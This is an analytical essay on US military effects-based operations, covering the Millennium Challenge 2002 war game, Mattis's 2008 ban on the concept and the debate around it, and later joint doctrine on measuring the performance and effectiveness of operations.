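Millennium Challenge, the command's biggest trial of its ideas, ran from 24 July to 15 August 2002. It cost $250 million and involved 13,500 personnel in live exercises and at simulation sites. U.S. Joint Forces Command's *Millennium Challenge 2002 Final Report* describes it as the country's largest joint experiment. It tested whether a headquarters with an ONA, using effects-based operations, could quickly and decisively defeat a determined enemy in 2007.

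The American side, Blue, had a staff of 350 under Lieutenant General B. B. Bell. Paul Van Riper, the approach's leading opponent, led a Red team of 90. He had also played the enemy in the command's previous big experiment, Unified Vision 2001. Zenko (2015) recounts in *Millennium Challenge* that the controllers of that game told him Blue had destroyed all 21 of his buried missiles, although Blue's commander had never known where they were. The controllers had assumed that future sensors would find them. The command then reported to Congress that the experiment supported effects-based operations.

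In 2002 Blue opened with an eight-point ultimatum that ended in a demand for surrender. Van Riper concluded that Blue would attack whatever he did, so he struck first with missiles launched from the shore, aircraft and commercial ships, and with speedboats full of explosives. Red sank 19 ships, including the aircraft carrier, in what he estimated was five or ten minutes. A flaw in the linked simulations had kept Blue from shooting down missiles launched by aircraft. A retired naval officer recalculated the losses without any hits from those missiles and found that Blue would have lost only one ship fewer.

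Kernan had the ships refloated. Airborne troops and Marines were waiting to carry out live landings within a 36-hour window. Zenko thinks such interference was almost inevitable because Congress had required a live exercise and a simulation in one event. Kernan also reasonably argued that an experiment with real troops cannot run for as long as the enemy chooses to hold out.

The controllers did much more than restart the game. In *Opposition Force Senior Mentor's Observations of Millennium Challenge 2002*, Van Riper (2002) reports that from 29 July they decided which of his air defences would stay switched on. They also refused him chemical weapons and scripted the surrender of two islands that Blue lacked the strength to attack. When Blue's sensors could not find Red's commander, they scripted his location each day until his planned death. Van Riper was a party to the dispute, and his report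 was not public until its partial release in 2024, which National Security Archive's *Rigged War Game Exposed US Vulnerability to Low-Tech Warfare* (2024) describes. But in its own final report, which Zenko quotes, the command agreed with his main point, conceding that the controllers came to constrain Red "to the point where the end state was scripted".

After 29 July, the experiment could not test whether ONA predicted an enemy's reactions, because the controllers were choosing them. The opening days are more informative. An intelligence summary of 15 July, organised by the same six systems as the database, had noted that Red's aircraft were training over water in a way consistent with many weapons reaching an American ship at nearly the same time. Blue had this information and was still surprised. This is only one failure in one game, and it is evidence against how the staff used the information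 more than against collecting it.

Van Riper describes a similar failure over communications. Knowing that Americans could intercept electronic messages, he sent sensitive orders by courier and had control towers signal to aircraft with lights. The ONA database included these methods, but the controllers who modelled Blue's attacks on his network assumed that once certain nodes were gone, Red would switch to mobile and satellite phones, which Blue could listen to. They changed this assumption only after detailed briefings. The diagram of nodes may well have been accurate, but the controllers wrongly supposed that Red would use the remaining nodes as an American headquarters would.

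He also reports that a Blue operation to get transport aircraft past long-range missiles cut civilians off from medical care, even though earlier strikes had already destroyed the missiles. ONA was meant to identify such side effects. He disputes that a planned raid on a terrorist group proved ONA's value, as Blue's commander claimed. By his account, the idea for the raid came from information that a special operations cell among the controllers had given to Blue, and staff connected it to the database afterwards.

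Some of his complaints are weaker. He saw almost no Blue diplomacy or propaganda and took this as evidence that Blue was not practising effects-based operations at all. The controllers later told him that Blue had run many information operations whose products never reached his team. If so, the exercise failed to deliver the non-military part of the method to the team it was supposed to influence.

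### From experiment to doctrine

Kernan was cautious in public a month later. At a press briefing, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Gen. Kernan And Maj. Gen. Cash Discuss Millennium Challenge's Lessons Learned* (2002), he said that only two of the four main concepts were going forward for approval and that effects-based operations needed more work. He called ONA "a great idea", but said that people had assembled it by hand and that the tools for predictive analysis were "not there yet".

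The 2004 pamphlet gives a more favourable account of the same experiment. It reports that ONA showed very strong potential and contributed to Blue's success, and that participants found it useful for preparing meetings and understanding the situation. The command sent the Pentagon a proposal for ONA in the same month as Kernan's briefing, and the council of senior officers that approves military requirements endorsed the final version in December 2003. The favourable evidence came largely from surveys and observers' judgments. It suggests that staff officers liked having the information, but it does not measure how often predicted effects occurred. Because controllers had scripted Blue's victory, ONA's contribution to it is hard to establish.

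The multinational experiments also concentrated on process. One tested how allied headquarters shared information, and the command planned a follow-on to try effects-based planning among allies. Such trials could show whether officers from several countries could fill in one database and agree on a plan. To test the plan's causal claims, the organisers would have needed to write down a forecast and compare it with what an enemy did when free to act against it.

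Meanwhile, the method spread into ordinary planning. The Secretary of Defense had directed every regional command to set up a standing headquarters by fiscal year 2005, and building ONAs was to be one of its main jobs. By December 2005, the draft of the armed forces' main planning manual included SoSA. Vego (2006), in *Campaign Phasing and the New Joint Publication 5-0*, objected that the draft defined an enemy's centre of gravity properly but then made the idea useless by including it in a systems diagram. In 2006, Joint Forces Command issued a commander's handbook that applied the approach to planning, execution and assessment.

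The forecasting tools were still inadequate. In *Effects-Based Approaches to Operations* (English and Coombs, 2008), a collection published by the Canadian defence department, Colonel J. F. Cottingham distinguishes two versions of the idea. He thinks the version for winning battles had arguably already changed warfare, but the broader version, which used every instrument of national power, still lacked the technology to make it practical. Kernan had said much the same six years earlier.

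### Exploring many models

Joint Forces Command had paid for contrary advice before Millennium Challenge. Paul Davis, an analyst at the research organisation RAND, drew on a project for the command's leaders to write *Effects-Based Operations: A Grand Challenge for the Analytical Community*. Davis (2001) supports planning by effects and thinks existing combat models served it badly, because they counted destroyed equipment and ignored fear, confusion and morale. But he warns that an analysis built on best estimates can be "misleading and even dangerous" when the uncertainty is as large as it is here.

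Davis's reason is that war takes place in a complex adaptive system. The people in it keep reassessing and changing course, and an observer sees those changes late and indirectly, if at all. Small accidents can have large results, and the order in which news arrives can alter a leader's decision. He points to the Kosovo war of 1999, when almost all of NATO's leaders expected the Serbian leader Slobodan Milosevic to give in soon after the bombing began. Milosevic held out for 78 days, and analysts still cannot say which pressure made him give in.

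Davis recommends exploratory analysis, in which the analyst builds a simple model with few variables and runs it across the full range of their plausible values. More detailed models, war games and historical research help to set the ranges and to check that the simple model has not left out anything important. The commander receives a likely outcome, a best case and a worst case, and sees which assumptions separate success from failure. The best and worst cases are set by judgment at roughly 90 per cent limits.

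In one of Davis's worked cases, a defender must stop an armoured invasion with aircraft and missiles alone. Conventional models assumed that brave attackers would keep advancing until they had suffered very heavy losses, which made the task look extremely demanding. Davis treats the breaking point, the level of loss at which an army stops, as uncertain and dependent on factors such as morale and cohesion. He then compares spreading the strikes along the invading columns with concentrating them on the leading units. Concentration is unlikely to do much worse, and it may stop the attackers far sooner if their breaking point is low, so a commander can sensibly choose it without knowing what that point is.

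Adding ground troops to the defence changes the answer, because the enemy may overrun them if the estimate is wrong. Davis would have the commander first make the worst case less severe, for instance by placing the troops further back or delaying the invader with early strikes, and leave the troops out if the danger is still too great.

Under the same approach, the invented port closure has a best estimate of 0.33, with a range from 0.17 to 0.59 if every link might be off by 0.1. A rival plan with only two links, at 0.6 each, would have a best estimate of 0.36 and, with the same error, a range from 0.25 to 0.49. A program that ranks plans by best estimate would place the rival higher, although the difference of 0.03 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either estimate. The ranges give a planner better grounds for choosing the shorter plan if failure would be disastrous, or the port closure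 if it takes few resources to try and is easy to reverse.

Exploratory analysis still depends on judgment, since someone has to choose the variables and their ranges. If nobody thinks to include the possibility that Red will strike first, no number of runs will reveal it. Often, no plan will perform best across the whole range. Davis therefore wants commanders to watch events closely and prepare to change the plan, because he thinks adaptation is more promising than prediction.

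## The case for dropping effects-based operations in 2008

General James Mattis, a Marine, took over Joint Forces Command in November 2007. On 14 August 2008, in *USJFCOM Commander's Guidance for Effects-based Operations*, he told his staff that the command would no longer "use, sponsor, or export" the terms and concepts of effects-based operations (EBO), operational net assessment (ONA) and system-of-systems analysis (SoSA). The ban covered training, work on doctrine and the command's support for the colleges that educate officers of all the services.

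Mattis's order bound only his own command. He could not rewrite joint doctrine (the manuals for operations involving more than one service), although his command drafted many of the ideas that went into it. He told his staff to keep using the two main joint manuals as the authority on "effects" in the sense of desired outcomes. He left NATO's "effects-based approach" out of his criticism because he thought it was mostly about coordinating civilian and military agencies. He also credited the Air Force's targeting specialists with measuring effects successfully on what he called closed systems.

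Officers disagreed about how much of the banned idea was already in the joint manuals. Mattis found very little of it there. But in Joint Force Quarterly's *Focus on Land Warfare* (2009), his ally Paul Van Riper pointed out that both manuals still printed SoSA's diagram of six overlapping systems, without the name. In the same issue, Colonels Carpenter and Andrews of the Air Force counted the word "effects" in successive editions of the planning manual. They found no uses in 1995, three in 2002 and 124 in 2006. The ban therefore stopped the command that had promoted the idea hardest, but left much of the idea's vocabulary in the manuals everyone else used.

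### Nine objections

Mattis lists nine objections, which he attributes to the Army, the Marine Corps and "other observers". In his notes, he cites an Army bulletin from February 2007 and slides from a Marine Corps conference in September 2005 as the sources. In 2005 he was running the Marines' command for developing new concepts, so the list is less independent of him than it looks. The objections overlap and amount to four arguments.

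| Argument | Mattis's objections | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can predict a free opponent | EBO assumes a predictability that nobody can achieve; it cannot anticipate how leaders and societies react; it discounts passion, imagination and willpower | Mainly conceptual, since it rests on what an opponent is |
| Nobody can know enough | It calls for knowledge of the enemy that nobody can get | Partly conceptual, partly a question of what intelligence staffs can find out |
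| It pulls decisions upwards | It is too prescriptive and overengineered; it promotes centralisation and micromanagement; the staff leads it instead of the commander | Empirical: researchers could compare headquarters that use it with others that don't |
| It confuses people | It fails to give subordinates clear and timely direction; its terms are hard to understand | Empirical: researchers could give officers both kinds of order and see what they do |

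Mattis offers little checkable evidence for his empirical claims. He refers to mediocre results in unnamed exercises and experiments, and to studies that partly blamed EBO for the Israeli army's poor performance in Lebanon in 2006.

### A free opponent

Mattis's main argument is that enemies have free will, so they will always affect events unpredictably. He thinks no amount of technology or training would change this. If he is right, better software could not have made operational net assessment (ONA) work.

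He took much of this from two Australian Army officers, Justin Kelly and David Kilcullen. Their paper *Chaos versus Predictability* (2004) argues that nobody can reliably forecast how a political community will respond to pressure. American troops in Somalia in 1993 held back early in their mission to show restraint, and the clan leader Mohammed Farah Aideed took this as a sign that their generals feared casualties. When soldiers kill a guerrilla in a cave, his death also affects his relatives and everyone loyal to them, so forecasting the consequences would require knowing about all those people. Kelly and Kilcullen also doubt that a democracy could agree on which pressures to apply, since governments had enormous trouble organising a national response even to salt in farmland.

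One of Kelly and Kilcullen's historical cases, the British attempt in 1915 to force the Dardanelles and knock Turkey out of the First World War, is weaker than it looks. Warships had to silence the forts, pass through the straits and bombard Constantinople. Then the Turkish government had to lose its nerve, the Balkan states had to realign, and Austria-Hungary had to turn its attention to them. Kelly and Kilcullen stress that at least three of these six steps required governments to respond as the British hoped. But the naval attack failed against the forts, so most of those responses were never tested. The Turkish reaction to the later Allied landings is better evidence, because the Turks became more committed to the German side.

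Mattis borrows from the Australians Kelly and Kilcullen but makes their claim stronger. They wrote that a systems approach "does not guarantee" that anyone can predict second- and third-order consequences. Mattis quotes the rest of their sentence and calls such prediction an illusion. Their wording is a reason for caution about EBO, but not for the ban that his wording supports. Kelly and Kilcullen still found the ideal behind EBO highly attractive, and thought armies should keep working towards it. Mattis also credits Clausewitz, the Prussian theorist of war, with a sentence about chance, uncertainty and friction that Kelly and Kilcullen wrote themselves.

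In its strongest form, the argument would also rule out the method Mattis prefers. He wants orders that link ways and means to achievable ends, and judging whether an end is achievable requires predicting something about the enemy.

Milan Vego, a professor at the Naval War College, has the same difficulty in his Joint Force Quarterly essay. He argues that a diagram of nodes and links leaves out much of what decides wars. A staff can rate an army's morale as low, medium or high, but it can hardly measure a small unit's will to fight. Even a count of tanks may mislead if someone reports it falsely or a tired commander misreads it. Yet Vego also expects a good commander to anticipate the enemy's reaction correctly and have his next move ready, an ability he considers largely intuitive. He therefore objects less to prediction itself than to predicting with diagrams. Neither he nor Mattis offers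 evidence that commanders' forecasts come true more often than a model's.

Carpenter and Andrews reply that nobody was promising certainty. They quote Air Force doctrine from April 2007, which describes war as a clash of complex adaptive systems, acknowledges that cause and effect are often hard to trace, and calls for planners to allow for the enemy's response. This answers Vego's charge that advocates of systems thinking treat the enemy as passive, at least for the Air Force's written doctrine. Airmen were less careful in public. *Improvisation Won't Do It* (2008), an editorial in Air & Space Forces Magazine, states flatly that planned strikes on high-value targets forced Serbia to give in over Kosovo in 1999, although analysts could not agree on which pressure had worked.

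### Power grids and railways

Mattis accepts that effects-based thinking can help against "closed systems" such as power grids, road networks and railways. He contrasts these with war as a whole, which he calls a complex adaptive system, but he does not define "closed". The distinction makes sense if "closed" means that a system's response to damage follows from its known structure rather than from an opponent's choices.

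Suppose a city needs 900 megawatts and draws it from three power lines that can carry 400 each. The city is 100 megawatts short if an attacker cuts one line and 500 short if he cuts two. An engineer can work this out without knowing anything about the government. But with two lines down, the government has to decide who gets the remaining 400 megawatts. It may black out every home and keep the radars running, and the engineer cannot tell from drawings of the grid whether it will.

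In Joint Force Quarterly, Van Riper makes a slightly different distinction, between systems with a fixed, tightly coupled structure and those whose parts keep changing how they relate to one another. An attacker can find and cut the important links in a fixed system, but the links in an economy or a social group are often hidden or temporary, and when one breaks, people find a way around it. Planners who treat an economy or a social group like a fixed system will therefore attack links that no longer matter.

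His argument from chess is much less convincing. He says there are about 10¹²⁸ possible games, far more than the 10⁸⁰ atoms in the universe, and concludes that no computer could trace how one action spreads through a system as complex as an economy. But a chess program doesn't need to trace every game to choose good moves, and one beat the reigning world champion in 1997. Chess is tractable because its rules never change and both players can see the whole board. An economy is hard to forecast mainly because it lacks these features, and less because it has so many possible outcomes.

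Van Riper counts air defence networks among the systems that planners can treat as fixed. His own tactics in Millennium Challenge suggest that such networks stay fixed only briefly, since he replaced radio with couriers and signal lamps. Power grids also have operators, who repair lines and ration supply. A forecast of which areas will lose power tonight may be very good, but a forecast for next month depends on what the operators do. In practice, Mattis's exception covers the link from task to effect, such as bombing a substation to cut the power, for a limited time, but not the link from a blackout in the capital to the government giving in.

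Mattis lists four ideas that he thinks joint doctrine had been right to keep:

- studying a society's history, culture, politics and economy, and how military, civilian and international organisations interact there
- using mission analysis to work out and describe what the commander intends
- using nodal analysis for targeting
- periodically assessing whether an operation is making progress towards its objectives

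The 2008 guidance keeps more of the banned method than its tone suggests. The Army's bulletin, excerpted in Small Wars Journal's *Army Doctrine Update* (2008), tells soldiers that EBO "is not part of joint or Army doctrine", but also tells them to describe their surroundings under the six headings that SoSA used, plus the physical environment and time. Van Riper considered those six headings flawed. A staff could therefore obey Mattis and the Army and still collect much of what an ONA database had held, as long as nobody used it to compute effects.

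The fourth idea mattered most for later practice. Mattis credits EBO with reviving assessment, because it made staffs look beyond target damage. But he warns that it is hard to judge how a physical attack has changed anyone's behaviour, and he rejects an "algebraic approach" to measuring effects. He keeps the requirement to assess but does not say how staffs should do it.

### Knowledge and the pull towards headquarters

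The argument about knowledge is strongest against ONA, which could trace side effects only through links that somebody had already recorded. It is weaker against the airmen's version, because the Air Force doctrine that Carpenter and Andrews quote treats comprehensive knowledge as important but hard to get, and they expect commanders to weigh the time available against the risk of not knowing. Mattis's own first idea, understanding a society's history and politics, also takes a lot of knowledge, but he would use it to inform a commander's judgment, which can start from whatever knowledge the commander has.

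Mattis also blames EBO for a "counterproductive information appetite" in American headquarters. He does not explain how EBO creates it, but the mechanism is easy to infer. If a staff believes that more data will improve its forecast, it has no obvious point to stop collecting it. While the staff waits, the enemy moves and some of the data goes out of date. The people who hold the data also become the judges of whether an action is wise, so a captain in the field has to ask them.

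Vego adds that only a country's political leaders can direct diplomacy, information, armed force and economic pressure together, so the more a plan depends on combining them, the fewer of its decisions a military commander can make. In the invented plan against Red, for example, a general could order the runway cratered but could not order sanctions.

Mattis's alternative is the mission-type order, which gives a subordinate a task and its purpose and leaves the method to him. The preface to the US Army's *FM 3-0 Operations* (2008), published six months before his guidance, calls this the preferred style of command. Van Riper explains its value with the example of a bridge. A commander ordered only to seize the bridge will seize it and stop, but one who also knows that the purpose is to keep the enemy from moving south will look for other ways across, such as a nearby ford or barges, and block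 those too. Similarly, a commander who knows that reinforcements are due to land at an airfield will try to capture it without wrecking the runway.

Carpenter and Andrews answer that effects suit such orders very well, and that a mission-type order is itself EBO on a small scale. They are logically right, because "the enemy cannot move south" is a change in the enemy's condition, wanted because it serves an objective, which makes it an effect. Van Riper nearly concedes this when he writes that Deptula and Warden could have called their method "purpose-based" or "intent-based" and lost nothing. But defending EBO this way makes it much less of an innovation, since Van Riper traces mission-type orders to the nineteenth-century Prussian general Helmuth von Moltke.

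Neither side compared headquarters with and without EBO to see whether it centralised command in practice. Carpenter and Andrews blame centralisation on better communications, which tempt senior officers to interfere, and on commanders' fear that a small mistake will have large political consequences. Both causes are plausible, and both would have operated without EBO. Ken White, a commenter quoted in Small Wars Journal's *And the EBO beat (debate) goes on…* (2008), found it odd that a service that insists on controlling all aircraft in a theatre from one headquarters should praise decentralised command. His criticism is fair, although airmen centralised control of aircraft long before anyone spoke of EBO. Joint Forces Command's version probably did move decisions to higher levels of command, because it needed specialists and a central database. The charge of centralisation is much harder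 to sustain against a commander who simply states the effect he wants.

### Confusing words

Van Riper blames some of the confusion on the Army, which had renamed its fire support coordinators "effects coordinators". The Army wanted them to consider deception and electronic warfare along with artillery, but Van Riper says doctrine had required this since the Korean War. Other headquarters copied the name. According to Van Riper, an expanded and flawed version of Warden and Deptula's targeting method then spread to their effects cells and added to the confusion. The Army went back to the old title in early 2007.

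He also complains in Joint Force Quarterly that the joint manuals had inserted effects between objectives and tasks and had dropped the statement of intent. He thinks the new layer added nothing because the examples only restated the task in the past tense. The task was to defeat Red's attack, and the effect was "defeated Red's attack". He writes that this was all the American taxpayer had bought after tens of millions of dollars of work.

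That is a fair complaint about a badly written effect, but it does not show that tasks and effects are the same, because "defeat" already names a result. Putting "bomb the transformers" in the past tense gives only "bombed the transformers", and the air defences may still be working. A statement of purpose would make the same distinction, so Van Riper can say that officers never needed a new word. But a separately stated effect gives the staff something to check afterwards. A subordinate can act on "so that the enemy cannot move south", but someone has to decide which roads to watch, and for how long, before reporting that it worked.

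The evidence that officers were confused is anecdotal. Vego quotes a 2006 order telling an Israeli division to make "swarmed, multi-dimensional, and simultaneous attacks", which gives its commander little idea of what to capture or why. In Small Wars Journal's *Assessment of Effects Based Operations (Updated)* (2008), Bill Moore recalls having high hopes for EBO until he was trained in it. He noticed that everyone assumed their own actions were creating the effects. By contrast, Armed Forces Journal's *Live on, EBO* (2009) calls the method critical to success. It is a letter from someone who had used EBO on the Pacific Command staff in 2003 and later managed effects for an Army division in Iraq.

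Carpenter and Andrews propose a common vocabulary, joint definitions and better education. This is their weakest reply, because Joint Forces Command had by then spent about eight years on the subject and issued pamphlets and a handbook, yet allies and services still used the words differently. Mattis's remedy was also incomplete, since officers trained by his command would still find "effects" throughout the planning manual.

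### Did Mattis aim at the right idea?

Airmen complained that Mattis was blaming them for Joint Forces Command's work. Armed Forces Journal's *Maligned and misunderstood* (2009) argues that EBO's original principles did not require perfect intelligence or inhibit initiative on the battlefield. Carpenter and Andrews wanted EBO, ONA and SoSA to "sink or swim" separately. They noted that the services had objected when Joint Forces Command combined the three.

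The complaint is partly right. Mattis does write that others had stretched the concepts beyond their original purpose, so Air & Space Forces Magazine is unfair to claim that he made no effort to separate them. But in his order he bans all three together and calls their underlying principles "fundamentally flawed", which goes further than his own exception for closed systems allows. The doctrine he attacked had also been changing. Van Riper reports that in its 2006 handbook the command had already dropped the link with ONA and retreated from the boldest claims, though he thought the new procedures were cumbersome. Mattis agreed that EBO had come to resemble the art of war more than a calculation, but he thought the term had too many meanings to be worth saving.

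The airmen's defence also lets them explain away any failure. White cites another commenter, Wilf Owen, who remarked that people credit successes to EBO in hindsight and blame failures on EBO "poorly done".

Carpenter and Andrews have a similar problem with their title, "Combat Proven". Mattis had claimed that precision bombing alone was ineffective in 1991, 1999 and 2003. They reply that no country uses one instrument of power in isolation, so judging any of them alone is pointless. This is a good answer to Mattis, but it undermines their own claim that the 1991 and 1999 wars proved EBO, because if observers cannot separate the effects of the bombing from everything else that happened, they cannot separate the effects of the planning method either.

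### Rivalry between the services

Some airmen thought the argument was really about money and status. Air & Space Forces Magazine, which belongs to an association that supports the Air Force, argues that ground officers saw EBO as a threat to their budgets and dominance. Its evidence includes a statement by Army Colonel Gary Cheek that many senior Army leaders regarded EBO as a way for bombing enthusiasts "to line Air Force coffers at the expense of land forces". Mattis had made up his mind before he took over the command. In 2005 Van Riper sent Marine and Army leaders an email attacking EBO as the worst of several "vacuous slogans", and Mattis replied that he disagreed with nothing in it.

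The Air Force was in a poor position to respond in 2008 because Defense Secretary Robert Gates had forced out both its civilian head and its chief of staff in June. Small Wars Journal's *More on EBO (Updated)* (2008) excerpts an article reporting that Air Force headquarters at first referred questions about the guidance to retired officers. One of them, Lieutenant General Thomas McInerney, called the guidance parochial and biased, and urged other commanders to ignore it. Deptula, who was still serving, stood by EBO and said he welcomed the debate.

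Rivalry could explain why the guidance included a passage on the failures of bombing, which Carpenter and Andrews reasonably found out of place in a document meant to clear up confusing terms. But it does not explain why Mattis mainly targeted ONA and SoSA. Both were products of his own headquarters, whose staff Deptula described as "ground-centric", and Mattis spoke well of the Air Force's targeting methods. The Air Force also had budgets to protect, so the same suspicion applies to EBO's defenders. Wanting more money for infantry would not make an officer wrong that a database will not reveal what an enemy's ruler is going to do.

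## How current assessment doctrine measures performance and effectiveness

Mattis had kept the requirement to assess operations, but the joint manuals of the time gave little guidance on how to do it. *Effective Operational Assessment* (Michael, 2010), written by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, found that the manuals discussed assessment in general terms and preferred numbers because numbers leave less room for interpretation. Staffs therefore invented their own methods. Most collected far too many figures, and many spent more time on reports than on analysis.

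American doctrine has since settled on a more modest approach than effects-based operations. Planners name the effects they want and choose a few indicators for each one. The staff watches the indicators, and the commander judges what they mean. The 2026 manual from the five services' Air Land Sea Space Application Center (ALSSA) gives three reasons for relying on judgement: numbers cannot describe some important features of a war, combining numbers with written reports gives a result that is no longer a number, and somebody with military experience has to decide what the indicators mean together.

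This approach avoids most of Mattis's objections. A staff that watches for the enemy's reaction doesn't have to forecast it in detail, and needs only the information that bears on its own objectives. But officers who judge their own operation have a strong motive to believe it is working, so much of the manual is about making sure they base their judgement on evidence.

### Three changes of definition

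Before 2017, American doctrine treated a measure of effectiveness (MOE) as a criterion. The US Department of Defense's *Establish Measures of Effectiveness*, an entry in a Pentagon list of business functions, preserves the older wording, which describes criteria for assessing changes in behaviour, capability or surroundings and ties them to an end state, an objective or an effect. The National Academies' *Making the Soldier Decisive on Future Battlefields* (2013), a study of small army units, used the term in the same sense and noted that MOEs are usually more subjective than measures of performance (MOPs). Indicators were separate information that supported the measures. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Commander's Handbook* of 2011 had a section on setting thresholds for indicators.

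The June 2017 edition of *Joint Planning*, the Joint Chiefs of Staff's main planning manual, merged the two layers. It redefined an MOE as "an indicator used to measure a current system state", with several observations over time to show change, and an MOP as an indicator of a friendly action, tied to whether the unit accomplished its task.

This change reflected the fact that no single measure can settle whether an effect has occurred. An operation either meets a criterion or doesn't, whereas an indicator needs no pass mark and is only evidence, which may be weak or misleading. But the new definition also dropped the requirement that every MOE be connected to something the commander wanted, and it covers any change that somebody observes more than once.

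In February 2020 ALSSA, then called ALSA, removed the detailed discussion of MOPs and MOEs from its manual because both were types of indicator. It added a method for turning a desired outcome into questions a staff must answer, and those questions into indicators. The change amounted to a concession that sorting measures into MOPs and MOEs does not make them useful, because a staff can correctly label a count as an MOE and still have no reason to collect it.

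The April 2026 edition restored the distinction in a new appendix. ALSSA explains there that the two terms help keep performance and effect separate, which implies that the 2020 edition had simplified too much. The appendix notes that the right MOPs are usually easy to choose and the right MOEs are usually hard, so a staff that doesn't separate them will probably fill its list of indicators with measures of its own activity.

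The definitions also shifted slightly. An MOP now shows "how well an action is executed", so a unit that finishes a task badly can score badly. But the main text of the manual still uses the 2017 idea of task accomplishment.

NATO's definitions are close to the American ones. The CIMIC Centre of Excellence's *Measures of effectiveness (MoE) and measures of performance (MoP)*, a handbook page for officers who work with civilians, defines an MOE as a metric for the current state of a system and an MOP as a metric for whether a force has accomplished its actions. The page also includes the question of whether the force is on track to reach the intended state in the planned time, which restores the target that the American definition leaves out.

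The handbook's example lists some measures of effectiveness as measures of performance (MOPs). A military team visits village leaders, starts discussion groups in internet cafés and helps with voter registration, all to encourage villagers to take part in local government. The listed MOPs include the number of pro-government rallies and the share of favourable news stories. But villagers hold the rallies and journalists write the stories, so both belong under effectiveness. The number of leaders the team visited would be an MOP.

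### From the plan to a changed plan

The current process has six steps, which ALSSA takes from the joint planning manual:

1. While the plan is still taking shape, the staff works out what it will need to assess.
2. It writes an assessment plan that links objectives, effects and tasks to indicators, and says who will collect them.
3. During the operation, units and intelligence staff collect the information.
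4. The staff analyses it, looking for movement towards or away from the desired effects and for the causes of that movement.
5. The staff gives the commander its findings and recommendations.
6. The commander changes the operation or leaves it alone, and the staff updates the assessment plan to match.

Starting early gives the staff a baseline and tests the plan. If assessors cannot work out how to recognise an outcome, the units below them will probably have trouble planning to achieve it.

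In the manual's method for finding indicators, the staff first checks whether the outcome is specific enough to guide the units that must achieve it. In one example, a headquarters wants to help a partner country build "professional and self-sustaining security institutions". This is too vague, so the staff divides it into narrower outcomes, one of which is that the security forces are properly trained. That is still unclear, so the staff divides it again. When an outcome is specific enough, the staff lists the questions it must answer to know whether the outcome is coming about, and checks that somebody could answer each one with evidence. That evidence is the indicator.

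ALSSA warns assessors not to skip the questions and go straight to indicators. Those who do tend to list everything that has any bearing on the outcome, and then nobody can rank the items or see how they relate. The questions also limit the demand for information that Mattis complained about, because a staff can stop collecting when it has an answer. If the staff decides not to collect something, it reports the gap to the commander as a risk.

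Even a well-chosen indicator can be hard to interpret on its own. A unit that moves into a new area might count how often local people report enemy fighters. If reports increase, people may be coming to trust the unit. If reports later fall, people may have lost that trust, or there may be fewer fighters to report. The second explanation is more likely if the unit is also meeting the enemy less often, and in that case both the rise and the fall were signs of progress. A fall in enemy attacks is less encouraging if the unit's own casualties are rising, because the remaining attacks may be more effective.

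The last of the manual's six general questions is about what the command needs to do. An assessment that describes a situation without recommending anything is of limited use, although the recommendation may be to change nothing.

### Writing a measure

The new appendix sets out a format for a measure: the direction of change, the subject, what the subject does, the place, and the date when counting starts. One example is the measured change in the number of enemy combat patrols near City A since D-Day, the day the operation began. ALSSA prefers neutral wording because loaded words can sway the result. Someone who has to report the reduction in patrols may look harder for a reduction than for an increase.

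A measure in this form is still incomplete. Other parts of the manual say that an indicator may also need a threshold, meaning the level that counts as success, and that the collection plan should name a source. The Navy's version adds how often to collect the information, and NATO's adds the unit of measurement. With invented details, the measure for City A might look like this:

| Part | Entry | What can go wrong without it |
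|---|---|---|
| Direction | A fall is progress | The staff can present any movement as good news |
| Subject | Enemy combat patrols of ten or more soldiers | One unit counts a four-man checkpoint and another does not |
| Place | Within 15 kilometres of City A | The staff redraws the area after the patrols have moved |
| Baseline | Twelve a day, the average for the four weeks before D-Day | A single quiet or busy day distorts every later comparison |
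| Threshold | Fewer than four a day for two weeks | Reports say "improving" for years |
| Source | Drone flights over the same three roads at the same hours | Extra flights find extra patrols, although the enemy has sent out no more |

Such detail matters most to the people who collect the data. The manual quotes Adam Shilling of the Center for Army Analysis, who points out that junior soldiers and sergeants collect many of the indicators but cannot see the whole organisation. A sergeant told to report "enemy activity" must guess what headquarters wants, and another sergeant may guess differently.

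An indicator can also be a judgement, such as a commander's rating of a partner army on a scale from 1 to 5. Such scores have an order but no unit. A 4 is better than a 2, but not necessarily twice as good, and the step from 1 to 2 may not be as large as the step from 4 to 5. ALSSA objects to weighting such scores and combining them into an index. Its rule of thumb is to distrust a number if the assessor cannot tell the commander what it is a number of, such as attacks, casualties or flights.

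The manual contradicts itself on simple averages. Its chapter on planning treats averaging equally weighted scores as probably acceptable, but a later passage, reprinted from a 2018 article by Army officers Lynette Arnhart and Marvin King, calls the average of such scores "meaningless and misleading". The stricter rule is safer because an average can hide differences between districts. If two districts score 5 and two score 1, the average is 3, just as it is if all four score 3. The commander could move troops from the secure districts to the others in the first case, but has no obvious place to take them from in the second.

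### Grading against written levels

Arnhart and King recommend standards-based grading, in which the staff describes several possible states of affairs in advance and later decides which description fits. The staff begins with the goal, which becomes the top level. The bottom level is the worst state the situation could reach, which may be worse than the present one, so that the scale still applies if conditions collapse. The staff then looks for natural breaks in between, and normally finds three to seven levels in total. Each level is described in at least a paragraph, with enough detail to leave no doubt about where a given situation belongs. If the breaks are hard to find, the staff can place similar past conflicts on the scale and describe the differences.

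Arnhart and King think an assessment should be no finer than the staff's ability to measure, which favors written levels over a score out of a hundred. Few people could defend scoring a province's loyalty at 63 rather than 58, but they could give evidence that its governor now lives there and did not last year. The written levels also show what still separates the present state from the goal. However, real improvement within a level does not change the grade, so the staff needs to include a written explanation with it.

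The levels must measure results rather than activity. Suppose the objective is for a partner country's army to hold its northern border alone. A poor description of level 4 would be that coalition trainers have run courses for four of the army's six battalions. The trainers could reach that level just by running the courses, as a planning program could earn points just by issuing orders. A better description is that four of the six battalions have held their sectors for three months without coalition troops, because finishing the courses would not by itself raise the grade.

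Arnhart and King have seen staffs use red-to-green charts without defining the colours. The staffs move the marker towards green when they complete tasks, whether or not the situation has changed. Arnhart and King therefore want a working group to remain responsible for each grade, because written assessments otherwise tend to become lists of what the command has done. ALSSA adds that planners should define the colours before the data arrives. A staff that sets the boundary for green afterwards can put it just below the latest figure.

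### The 2012 campaign assessment in Afghanistan

The manual's main example of the method comes from the headquarters of the International Security Assistance Force, the NATO-led coalition in Afghanistan. In 2012 its commander wanted an assessment of the whole war, not only the military part. He wanted it to start discussion among senior leaders, involve the commanders below him, and identify things he could act on. Critics, including some Michael cites, had faulted earlier assessments in Afghanistan for using too many measures and making statistical mistakes.

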